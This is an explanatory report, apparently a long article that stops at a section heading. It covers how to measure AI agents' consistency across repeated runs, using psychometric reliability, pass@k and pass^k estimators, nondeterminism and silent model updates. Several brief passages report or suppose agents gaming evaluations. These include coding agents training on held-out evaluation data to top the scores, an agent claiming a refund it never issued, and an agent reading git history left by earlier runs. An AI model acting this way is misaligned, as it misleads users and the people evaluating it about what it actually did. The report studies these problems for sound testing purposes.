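# Measuring how consistently AI agents behave across repeated runs

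## Agents, repeated runs and what psychometrics means by reliability

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending a message, and choose its next step based on the result. The same agent may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Developers usually publish only the percentage of test tasks an agent solved, often from one attempt at each, which does not show whether it would solve the same tasks again. Psychologists have long faced this problem with people, whose test scores also vary from one sitting to the next, and psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, developed largely to deal with it. Its methods suit agents fairly well but need some adapting, because agents differ from people in ways that matter for testing and because psychometricians use "reliability" in a sense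 that engineers would not recognise.

### The parts of an agent test

Suppose an annoyed customer writes to a shop's AI customer-service agent, saying that a $60 pair of headphones arrived broken and asking for a refund. The agent has to confirm the customer's identity, check the refund policy, issue the refund, send a confirmation and close the ticket. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works through a very similar case.

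The *task* is the customer's request, together with the starting state of the shop's database and the criteria for success. A *run*, which Anthropic calls a "trial", is one complete attempt at the task from that starting state. The *trajectory* is the full record of the run, including all messages, actions and tool responses. A *grader* scores the run. It may be a few lines of code that check the database for the refund, a second language model that reads the conversation against a list of criteria, or a person. An agent can tell the customer that the refund is on its way when the database contains no refund, so a grader that reads only the conversation would pass a run that a database check would fail.

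The *scaffold* is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, tracks the state of the work and turns the model's text into actions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, note that researchers use "scaffold", "harness" and even "agent" for the same thing. Here "agent" always means the model and its scaffold together, because success depends on both. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on the same 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's success rate by 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks. Each combination of model and scaffold ran each task only once, so some of that gap may be luck. One scaffold came last for all three models, but if the rankings were random, some scaffold would still do so about one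 time in sixteen.

### A run as a draw with probability p

Much of the variation comes from the language model itself, which samples each word or word fragment from a probability distribution. A different word early on can lead to a different tool call, after which two runs of the same task may have little in common. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, add causes outside the model: ambiguous task descriptions, slow or overloaded external services, rules about retries and timeouts, and graders that match answers only approximately.

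The simplest useful model combines all of this into one probability. It assumes that each run of a given agent on a given task passes with a fixed probability p, like a toss of a weighted coin. Each task has its own p. The refund might have p = 0.9, while a request to redirect a partly shipped order might have p = 0.5. Testers can't observe p directly, so they estimate it as c/m, where c is the number of passes in m runs.

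A single pass is weak evidence about p. An agent with p = 0.5 passes its first run half the time, and an agent with p = 0.1 does so one time in ten. By the usual 5% convention, one pass rules out only values of p below 0.05. A tester who starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely should, after one pass, still put the chance that the agent fails the task more often than not at one in four. Repeated runs narrow the range, but even ten passes in a row don't rule out p = 0.75 by the same convention, because an agent with that value produces them nearly 6% of the time.

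The variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p). It is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and drops to 0.09 at p = 0.9. It is zero at p = 0 and p = 1, because every run then ends the same way.

The coin-toss model assumes that p stays the same from run to run and that the runs are independent. Careless test set-ups break both assumptions. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic found Claude reading the git history (the log of changes to a code project) left by earlier runs, which gave the later runs an unfair advantage. A shortage of memory on the test machine can also make a whole batch of runs fail together, and ten failures with one shared cause provide roughly as much information as a single failure.

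### Classical test theory

In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed treating marks on an essay the way astronomers treated sightings of a planet. The average judgement of competent examiners would count as the true mark, and each examiner's departure from it as error. Classical test theory grew out of that idea, and its central equation is

X = T + E

where X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. For one person, T is the average score over an imaginary endless series of sittings of the same test, and E is whatever separates a particular sitting from that average. The errors average zero because of how the theory defines T. So "true" is a slightly misleading word. A person's true score on a bad test is simply the score that person would average on that bad test.

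Across a group of people the variance of the observed scores splits into two parts, and reliability is the share that comes from real differences between the people:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

A value of 1 means that all the spread in the scores reflects differences between the people, and 0 means that it is all noise.

Psychologists can't observe T, so the most direct way for them to estimate reliability is to give the test twice and correlate the scores. The two sets of scores are X₁ = T + E₁ and X₂ = T + E₂. If the errors at the two sittings are unrelated to each other and to T, the scores share only T, so their covariance is Var(T). Dividing this covariance by the product of the standard deviations of X₁ and X₂ gives the correlation. If the errors also have the same variance both times, the correlation equals Var(T)/Var(X), which is the reliability.

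The assumptions are shaky for people, who remember the questions, get better with practice, grow tired or bored, and sometimes really change between sittings. A longer gap weakens memory but leaves more time for change, and the theory gives no correct length, so researchers have to use their judgement. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) used a reasonable gap of three weeks for its tests of attention and self-control in students. Theorists have had to define the true score with a thought experiment that the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld published in 1959, in which someone repeatedly asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations and washes his brain before asking again. His true score is the proportion of times he says yes.

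### What carries over to agents

Testers routinely use Lazarsfeld's procedure on agents. They delete the conversation, restore the database and start again, and the model keeps no memory of the previous attempt. If the reset is complete, practice and fatigue don't affect the next run (the leftover git history shows how a reset can fail). The true score on a task is then p, and the error is the difference between p and a run's score of 0 or 1.

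Textbooks often assume that error variance is the same for everyone tested. With pass-or-fail results it differs between tasks, because it equals p(1 − p), where p is the task's true score. The definition of reliability still applies if Var(E) is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks. But a single standard error for all tasks would overstate the noise on tasks the agent almost always passes or almost always fails, and understate it on those in between.

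Agents can also repeat a test far more times than most people would. Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their agents 64 times on every question. Psychometricians usually have to pool the noise over a whole group because each person has taken the test only once or twice. With dozens of runs per task, a tester can estimate the noise on each task separately, and can see that the refund succeeds nearly every time while the redirected order succeeds only about half the time.

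Agents are harder to measure than people in one respect. A person who returns for a retest after three weeks is recognisably the same person, but a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight, or change the scaffold's instructions, without changing the product's name. The retest then compares two different agents, and any difference in the scores mixes ordinary run-to-run noise with the effect of the update. Doing both sets of runs close together, with the model version and scaffold fixed, avoids the problem, but the result applies only to that version.

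### Three meanings of "reliability"

Engineers call something reliable if it works when someone needs it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US standards agency, follows an international standard in defining reliability similarly, as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. In psychometrics, reliability is the variance ratio above, which concerns how well scores separate the things a test is meant to compare. Many people who work on agents use the word to mean that an agent does the same thing when it gets the same task again. This report calls that third property *consistency*.

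Published work does not keep these apart. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) starts from safety engineering and uses "reliability" as the broad term for four dimensions: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limited harm when something goes wrong. It defines all four separately from the agent's raw success rate. That is sensible, since an agent can do its job badly in the same way every time, but it also means that a high consistency score alone does not show that an agent is good at its job.

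Two hypothetical agents show how much the meanings of reliability can differ. The first fails every run of every task. It is perfectly consistent, but an engineer would call it useless. Its psychometric reliability is undefined because its scores have no variance, so the formula divides zero by zero.

The second agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task (p = 0.9). A shop would much prefer this agent, although it would complete twenty requests without a failure only about 12% of the time. It is also fairly consistent, since two runs of the same task end the same way 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). But its reliability coefficient is 0 if the tasks are the things being measured, with scores meant to show which tasks are harder for this agent. The tasks do not differ in difficulty, so the true variance is 0. The error variance is 0.09, which makes the coefficient 0/(0 + 0.09) = 0. If the whole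 set were run twice, the tasks that failed the first time would be no more likely than the others to fail the second time.

For an agent that solves every task nine times out of ten, a coefficient of zero means only that the scores cannot be used to rank the tasks by difficulty, because the tasks are equally difficult for it. The coefficient also depends on which tasks are included. If the test also includes an equal number of tasks that this agent never solves, the true variance rises to 0.2025, the average error variance falls to 0.045, and the coefficient rises from 0 to about 0.82, though the agent behaves on the original tasks exactly as before.

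Psychologists use "reliable" in two senses. In the Stroop task, volunteers name the colour of the ink a word is printed in, and they slow down when the word spells a different colour. Hedge and colleagues note that every attempt to reproduce this effect in one large replication project succeeded, so experimenters call it reliable. But a task that affects nearly everyone to a similar degree is poor at ranking people, so researchers who study individual differences call the same kind of task unreliable. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, distinguishes absolute reliability, the amount of noise in a measurement, from relative reliability, the noise compared with the true differences between people. With a noise variance of 30, the coefficient of relative reliability is 0.14 if the true variance is 5 and 0.87 if it is 200.

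A reliability coefficient therefore means little unless we know what the scores are supposed to distinguish. If we compare the two invented agents instead of the tasks, one run of twenty tasks separates them almost perfectly, with about 18 passes for one and none for the other. The 90% agent's runs are just as noisy as before, but the noise is small compared with the difference between the agents. Hardy and colleagues make the general point that reliability depends on the object of measurement, the range of conditions over which the result should hold, and the particular test design, so a benchmark has no reliability independent of these.

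### Reliability and validity

Validity, unlike reliability, is the degree to which evidence and theory support what someone wants to conclude from a score. Noise limits validity, since a score that is mostly chance cannot predict anything else very well, but removing the noise does not make a test valid. If the refund grader checked only whether the agent's last message contained the words "refund issued", and the agent wrote them every time whether or not it had paid anyone, more runs would keep producing a perfect score without showing whether any refunds had been paid.

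CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research, is a less extreme example. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 model first scored 42%. A researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. With those faults fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. The new scaffold makes it a somewhat different agent, so the faults in the grading and tasks don't explain the whole gap. But a hundred more runs of the original test would only have made the 42% estimate more precise, without revealing the faults, which the researcher found by examining how the test produced its scores.

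## Stating the claim and designing the repeated runs

An engineer who says that the shop's refund agent "works" could mean that it handled ten test requests yesterday, that it would handle the same ten again tomorrow, or that it will handle whatever customers send this winter. These claims need different evidence. Testers should write down which one they mean before the first run, because the claim determines how to design the repeats and recording it early stops them from adjusting it to fit the results.

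### The parts of a testable claim

A testable version of the shop's claim might read: "In tests between 7 and 18 December, the 1 December release of the refund agent, running on a named and dated version of the model, completes each of these ten requests correctly with a probability of at least 0.9."

The release has to specify the instructions, tools and settings as well as the model, because they also affect the results. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes attaching a "Validity Passport" to every measurement of an AI system's behaviour. It would list the model version, tools, memory policy, prompts and sampling settings, along with the population and period that the result covers and the date it expires. The expiry date is justified because companies often change hosted models (those that customers reach over the internet).

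"Correctly" also needs a definition. For the broken headphones, testers might require exactly one $60 refund to the right account, a confirmation message and a closed ticket. An agent that gives up and asks a human for help fails this test harmlessly, but one that pays an impostor does damage. A safety claim would count only the second kind of failure. A loose definition can mislead testers. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), coding agents worked on improving a program that predicts flight delays. Ten of 312 runs broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on examples reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest scores. A tester who defined success as a high score would have chosen a rule-breaking run as the best.

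The claim must also specify whether it covers only these ten requests or the wider population they represent. Suppose the agent always solves five of the ten and never solves the other five. Every run scores 50%, so a few runs are enough to establish the score on this set. But if the ten are a random sample from thousands of requests, half of which the agent always solves and half never, the scores on other samples of ten would have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Running the original ten another hundred times would not reduce that uncertainty. Published error bars often omit it. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work on web applications, warns that its standard deviations cover only differences between runs and ignore the choice of its 32 applications.

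### Where run-to-run variation comes from

Much of the variation comes from how the model samples tokens (words or word fragments). A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks something other than the most probable token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable one, so the same input should produce the same output.

In practice it doesn't, as *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the computer does the arithmetic. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. The blogger msuiche, in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*,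 reports that Thinking Machines sent one request 1,000 times to a large Qwen model and got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. So the shop's agent may behave differently because other people are using the same server. Some models don't offer the temperature setting at all. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, used a temperature of 0.7 where providers allowed it but could not set one for Claude Fable 5.1.

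Tools add variation even if the model does the same thing twice. A search engine may return different pages, a website may change its layout, and a delivery company's tracking service may respond too slowly. Mustahsan and colleagues found that benchmark developers rarely measure how much variation any of these sources adds.

In customer-service benchmarks such as τ-bench, a second language model plays the customer. It might give the order number in its first message in one run and only after three questions in the next. Real customers vary too, so testers may want to keep this variation, but the simulated customer can then partly cause a failure. A fixed script would remove the variation, but a scripted customer can't answer questions that nobody foresaw.

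Graders vary as well, especially language models and people. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the same GLM-5.1-based coding agent five times on 32 scenarios. About 60% of the variance in its overall quality index came from whether the agent reached a finished state that passed formal verification, and much less came from the judges' scores. This suggests the agent was the main source of noise, but it doesn't fully separate agent noise from grader noise, because the judges saw new work each time and may have had good reason to score it differently.

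### 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much agents vary between runs when the tasks and settings stay the same. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub, where automated tests check each fix. They tested three models whose weights anyone can download: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding) and the larger Devstral-2. Each model worked in two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, which made six agents. They tested each agent at the temperature its developers recommend and at temperature 0. They ran each of these twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories.

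| Agent | Mean score (SD) at recommended temperature | Mean score (SD) at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

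The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across combinations. The widest gap came at temperature 0, where Devstral-2 in nano-agent scored 60.6% in one run and 66.6% in another. A developer who ran the benchmark once before and once after a change that had no effect could have seen a six-point improvement.

Temperature 0 did not lower the standard deviation for any of the six agents, and it was higher for four of them. I would not read much into the increase, because a standard deviation estimated from ten runs is itself uncertain by about a quarter. But the scores clearly still varied at temperature 0. It also cut DeepSWE-preview's score in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who chooses temperature 0 to remove noise may therefore still get noisy scores, and from a worse agent than the one customers use.

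The standard deviation of the score can be as low as 1.5 points even when results on individual tasks vary a lot, because the score is an average over 500 tasks and most of the noise cancels out. If the tasks vary independently, the variance of a run's score is the average of p(1 − p) divided by 500, where p is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task. A standard deviation of 1.5 points then implies an average p(1 − p) of about 0.11. Two runs of a task end differently with probability 2p(1 − p), so two full runs would disagree on roughly 22% of the tasks, even though their total scores might be almost the same.

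Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of trajectories token by token and recorded where they first differed. With DeepSWE-preview in the nano-agent scaffold, the median position was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. With Qwen3-32B in the same scaffold, it was token 9 at the recommended temperature and token 32 at temperature 0. These points typically fall within the first 1% of the trajectory.

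In one example, Qwen3-32B was run twice at temperature 0 on the same task, adding a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. The first 93 tokens were identical, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the model searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

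This pair shows that a trivial difference can change a run's outcome, but not how often that happens. Runs can also differ in wording and still reach the same result. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 6 to 11 versions of the same code per experiment at temperature 0, and all were correct.

### Replications with newer models

The models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested are well behind the best ones of late 2026, but newer open-weight models still vary a lot between runs. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared pairs of identical first attempts at web-development tasks at temperature 0. The result flipped between pass and fail on 11.5% of 980 tasks for M2.7 and on 12.7% of 820 tasks for GLM-5. In the five runs of *AgentLens*, the agent passed formal verification every time on 15 of the 32 scenarios, sometimes on 16, and never on one. But the overall index, on a scale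 of 0 to 100, had a standard deviation of only 0.94.

Some of the strongest commercial models look much steadier. *cua-speedrun* (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 computer-use tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The model fully solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs, and six in none. Across three runs of *EvoWeb*, Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but three runs give only a rough estimate.

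Part of this stability probably comes from the tasks being easy for the model, which leaves its results little room to vary. GPT-6 Astra might be much less consistent on tasks it solves only about half the time, so these results don't justify going back to single runs.

### What to fix and what to vary

Testers should fix the conditions specified in the claim and vary those that are meant to be unimportant. The shop's claim is about a particular release and ten requests, so the model version, instructions, tools, settings and time limits stay the same in every run, while the model's sampling and the customer's replies can vary. To claim that the agent copes with any reasonable wording of a refund request, the shop must also vary the wording. Psychometricians call a condition that is varied in this way a facet.

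Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment is a good example of a controlled set-up. They ran three coding agents on each of two models, 52 times per pairing. Every run had its own container (an isolated copy of the software environment) with the same data, instructions and computing budget, and no network access except to the model. All four of their machines ran every pairing, so a slow machine could not put one pairing at a disadvantage. Testers comparing two agents should also alternate between them, because if they finish all the runs of one before starting the other, a temporary problem at the model's provider will affect only one agent.

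Even so, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that users of a hosted model cannot hold the provider's side constant. They fixed the model's name, but the provider's software and load could change at any time. Their results therefore measure variation in the whole service, which is also what a customer would experience.

#### Resetting the environment

A complete reset covers everything the agent can read or change, including files, the inbox, browser cookies and any memory the scaffold keeps. *EvoWeb* opens a fresh browser session for every test. Testers can't reset live websites. They can use saved copies of the pages instead, but then the result applies only to those copies, and the agent never has to deal with a site that has changed.

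#### Timeouts, crashes and retries

Mustahsan and colleagues gave their agents 120 seconds per question and counted any timeout or unrecoverable error as a wrong answer, as a user would. That makes sense if users wouldn't wait any longer, although a different limit would give a different success rate. But users would never encounter a power cut at the testing lab, so testers can repeat a run interrupted by one. They must keep a record of the interrupted run and have written the rule for repeating runs before seeing any results.

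Dropping runs that crash or come back in the wrong format is risky, because they are rarely a random sample. Facchini asked several models to decide whether to invest in a start-up, changing only the founder's name and university. Out of 248,400 replies, 251 came back in the wrong format. In one model's runs, these clustered among founders with minority names or less prestigious universities, and late in the data collection, so leaving them out would have distorted the result. Facchini recovered all of them with a fixed rule. Agents have more chances to crash on long, difficult tasks, so discarding crashed runs will tend to make an agent look better than it is.

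Retry settings also need to match the shop's real system. If the test software silently repeats a failed request to the model up to eight times, while the real system gives up after one, some runs will pass the test that would have failed in the shop.

#### Rescoring the same trajectory

Testers can isolate the grader's noise by saving each trajectory and the final state of the environment, then grading them several times. The agent's work is the same each time, so any disagreement must come from the grading. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka reran delivered programs from scratch, the score changed by only about 0.0002, against a typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs, so scoring noise was negligible in their experiment. But regrading won't reveal mistakes that the grader makes every time.

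Human graders can differ far more. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an agent that conducts live job interviews. Two reviewers who scored interviews from the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on average. The stricter reviewer joined partway through, so the raw scores showed no improvement between March and August 2026. After the researchers adjusted for the reviewers, the agent's score had risen by 0.53 standard deviations. They argue that a new version of a language-model judge should count as a new reviewer too. If the judge changes between two tests, testers should therefore regrade a sample of old trajectories with the new judge before comparing the results.

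They also need to record which task each result belongs to, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises, because a total score can't show which tasks had different results between runs. For hosted models, I would also record the date and the model name that the server returns.

### Immediate and delayed retests

Repeating the runs straight away measures how much an agent's behavior varies while little else changes. Repeating them weeks later also captures the effects of any changes to the model, scaffold or tools in the meantime. Testers need both, because a delayed retest is hard to interpret without knowing how much the agent varies between immediate repeats.

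The hypothetical agent succeeds 90% of the time on each of twenty tasks, so two runs of a task in immediate succession disagree 18% of the time. If an update cuts its success rate to 70%, a run before the update and a run after it will disagree 34% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7). With ten runs per task before the update and ten after, the number of passes would fall from about 180 out of 200 to about 140, which is far too large a drop to be chance. On a single task, a fall from nine passes to seven could easily be luck.

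A model can change while its name stays the same. Some names are aliases, which providers redirect to new versions. Google's auto-updated alias "always points to the latest stable model", according to company documentation quoted in *Silent Updates* (2026). A dated version, or snapshot, is a safer choice, but its behaviour can change as well. Facchini sent identical prompts to the same dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 in September 2025 and September 2026, with 5,400 calls each time. In 2026 the model still favoured founders from elite universities, but the effect was about four fifths of its 2025 size. The cause is unclear, and the 2025 records don't include the model name the server returned. The other three models in the 2025 test were no longer available through the same route a year later.

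Changes can appear much sooner. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 under the same version name. A bias related to the order of the options had roughly halved, while another bias was the same to three decimal places. A retest that checks one behaviour can therefore miss a change in another. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a larger change in a dated snapshot of GPT-4o. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper attributes this to a silent update, but eight exact zeros could also come from a fault in the test software.

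Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give some idea of how common such changes are. They sent a one-letter prompt to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and checked whether the probabilities of the first output token had shifted. They found 37 suspected unannounced changes, on 29 of the models. That is 0.86 per model per year, or about a 7% chance in any given month. None of the 37 affected the 19 OpenAI services they monitored. Their test can't show what changed, or whether an agent would perform differently as a result.

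Faults on the provider's servers can affect an agent for hours or days. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping faults at Anthropic in August and September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong kind of server and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A batch of runs or a retest made entirely within that hour would have given a misleading picture of the model. Spreading each batch over several days reduces this risk.

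The scaffold can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in March and April 2026 to three changes in the software around the model. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another, a bug, kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The third added an instruction to write less, which cut performance by 3% in a later test. Customers who used the models directly saw no change. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, which suggests that a retest should include long and interrupted sessions if customers have them.

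There is no general rule for how long to wait between tests. For the interview agent, Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks the uncertainty from unrecorded changes grows as large as the biggest shift they saw around any of the agent's updates. They stress that this estimate is imprecise, and it comes from a single company. A team could reasonably start with a monthly retest, add one after every known change to the model or scaffold, and adjust the interval once it knows how much its own agent drifts.

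## Scoring repeated success on the same task

After the runs, the shop has a count of successes for each request. The usual summary is the overall success rate, which doesn't show how consistently the agent handles each request. An agent that always handles half of the requests and never handles the rest has the same success rate as one that handles every request half the time.

Two other scores tell these agents apart. Both are about k attempts at the same task: pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all of them succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then for one task

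pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

and the score for a set of tasks is the average over the tasks. With k = 1, both are just the success rate. With k = 5, the first agent scores 50% on both, while the second scores 97% on pass@5 and 3% on pass^5.

### When each score is useful

Researchers first used pass@k for code generation. A programmer can ask a model for five versions of a function, run the unit tests on each and keep one that passes, so a single success is enough. This works only if the programmer can recognise a good attempt and the bad ones do no harm. Neither condition holds for the refund agent. A correct second attempt would not recover $60 that the first attempt had sent to an impostor.

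*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k to score repeated success on the same task. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best agent tested, solved just over 60% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all eight runs, was below 25%. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, so the agent often failed because the customer had phrased the same request differently. GPT-4o is long out of date, but pass^k is now a common score for agents.

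### Estimating the scores from ten runs

Testers don't know p, so they have to estimate both scores from c successes in m runs. The standard estimates for one task are

pass@k: 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. *Statistics for AI/ML, Part 4* (2025) credits the first to a 2021 paper by OpenAI researchers, and Yao and colleagues gave the second.

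The formulas come from counting groups of runs. Ten runs contain C(10, 5) = 252 different groups of five. If nine of the ten runs succeeded, C(9, 5) = 126 of those groups contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 126/252 = 0.5. Each group consists of five separate attempts, so it contains only successes with probability p⁵. The average over all 252 groups is therefore an unbiased estimate, meaning that its expected value is p⁵, even though the groups overlap.

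Suppose the shop runs its agent ten times on each of its ten test requests and gets the invented results below. Request 5 concerns the broken headphones, and request 8 concerns the partly shipped order that the customer wants to redirect.

| Request | Successes in 10 runs | pass@5 | pass^5 | (c/m)⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (each) | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 9 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.590 |
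| 6 | 8 | 1.000 | 0.222 | 0.328 |
| 7 | 7 | 1.000 | 0.083 | 0.168 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.031 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.917 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.000 |
| Average | 7.3 | 0.941 | 0.481 | 0.512 |

The agent succeeds on 73% of attempts. If it tried a randomly chosen request five times, it would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once and a 48% chance of succeeding all five times. Most of that 48% comes from the four requests that never failed.

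### Two shortcuts

The last column of the table uses a simpler method, which raises each request's observed success rate to the fifth power. This gives 0.512, but the method's estimates are a little too high on average. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this "plug-in" estimate amounts to drawing five runs with replacement, so it can count the same success more than once.

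The bias is easy to see in a task with p = 0.9, where the true pass^5 is 0.590. If the agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, the plug-in estimate is exactly right and the unbiased estimate, 0.5, is too low. But the agent will succeed in all ten runs in 35% of tests, and the plug-in estimate is then 1. Over many tests of ten runs, the plug-in estimate averages 0.651 and the unbiased one 0.590. For pass@k, the plug-in estimate is too low on average, and the table would give 0.921 instead of 0.941.

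The plug-in estimate's one advantage is that it varies less from test to test. For a single task with p = 0.9, its typical error is smaller than the unbiased estimate's. But averaging over tasks reduces the random error and leaves the bias, so the unbiased estimate is more accurate with seven or more such tasks, and most benchmarks have far more.

The second shortcut is to raise the overall success rate to the fifth power, which gives 0.73⁵ = 0.207. This is less than half of 0.481, mostly because the two numbers measure different things rather than because of bias. If five customers each bring a request drawn at random from the ten, the agent will satisfy all five about 21% of the time. The chance of five successes rises to about 48% when a single randomly drawn request comes in five times, because that request may well be an easy one. The two numbers would be equal only if all the requests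 had the same p. The more the tasks differ in p, the larger the gap (for k = 2 it equals the between-task variance, which the intraclass correlation also uses).

An agent's chance of success varies widely across the tasks in real benchmarks. Bjarnason and colleagues measured an average success rate of 34.4% for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym on SWE-bench Verified. If the agent had the same success probability on every task, its pass^5 would be 0.5% and its pass@5 would be 88%. The actual figures were 15.5% and 52.9%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had a success rate of 63.5%, a pass^5 of 49.1% and a pass@5 of 76.2%.

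People often confuse the chance of succeeding k times on the same task with the chance of succeeding on k tasks drawn at random. *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (2025), an online explainer, defines pass^k as (c/n)ᵏ, where c is the number of successes in n runs. It calculates that an airline agent with a 70% success rate has a 34.3% chance of completing three consecutive rebooking requests. That is correct if the requests are drawn at random from the same mix as the test, but pass^3 as Yao and colleagues defined it would be higher if some rebookings are easier than others. A shop that serves a stream of different customers may care more about the explainer's number. Yao and colleagues' version suits work that recurs in the same form, such as a report that an agent compiles every night from the same template.

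### The uncertainty of pass^k

Milletarì and Kundu also derive the exact variance of the unbiased estimate for one task. In the notation used here it is

Var = Σ wᵣ (p²ᵏ⁻ʳ − p²ᵏ), summed from r = 1 to k

wᵣ = C(k, r) C(m − k, k − r) / C(m, k)

The estimate is an average over groups of k runs, so its variance depends on the covariance between groups. Two groups have nonzero covariance only if they share runs. If they share r runs, they contain 2k − r different runs, which all succeed with probability p²ᵏ⁻ʳ. If they shared none, the probability would be p²ᵏ, so the covariance is p²ᵏ⁻ʳ − p²ᵏ. The weight wᵣ is the chance that two groups picked at random share exactly r runs. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k.

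With ten runs and groups of five, 79% of pairs of groups share two or three runs. At p = 0.9, the formula gives a variance of 0.107, or a standard error of 0.33. That is more than half the true value of 0.59 and more than three times the standard error of the task's plain success rate (0.095). Splitting the ten runs into two separate groups of five and averaging the results would give a standard error of 0.35, so using all 252 groups reduces it only slightly. If the 252 groups were independent, the standard error would be 0.03.

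The errors on different tasks partly cancel. If we estimate p for each request as c/10, the standard error of the shop's 0.481 is about 0.05, though this standard error covers only these ten requests.

#### Ten successes out of ten

Even for these ten requests, 0.05 is too low. For the four requests that never failed, c/m is 1, so every term in the variance formula is 1 − 1 = 0. These four requests provide most of the score, but the formula treats their results as certain. Ten successes in a row don't rule out p = 0.75, where the true pass^5 is only 0.24. Similarly, ten failures out of ten give an estimated pass@5 of zero with a standard error of zero, although the agent might succeed one time in twenty.

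One remedy is to start from a prior, an assumption about which values of p are plausible before the test, and update it with the results. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues) recommends a Bayesian method of this kind because rankings by pass@k are often unstable when there are few runs. With a prior that makes every value of p equally likely, ten successes out of ten give an expected pass^5 of 0.69 instead of 1. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives 0.82. The method avoids false certainty, but with ten runs the result still depends noticeably on the prior.

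#### Why k can't be larger than m

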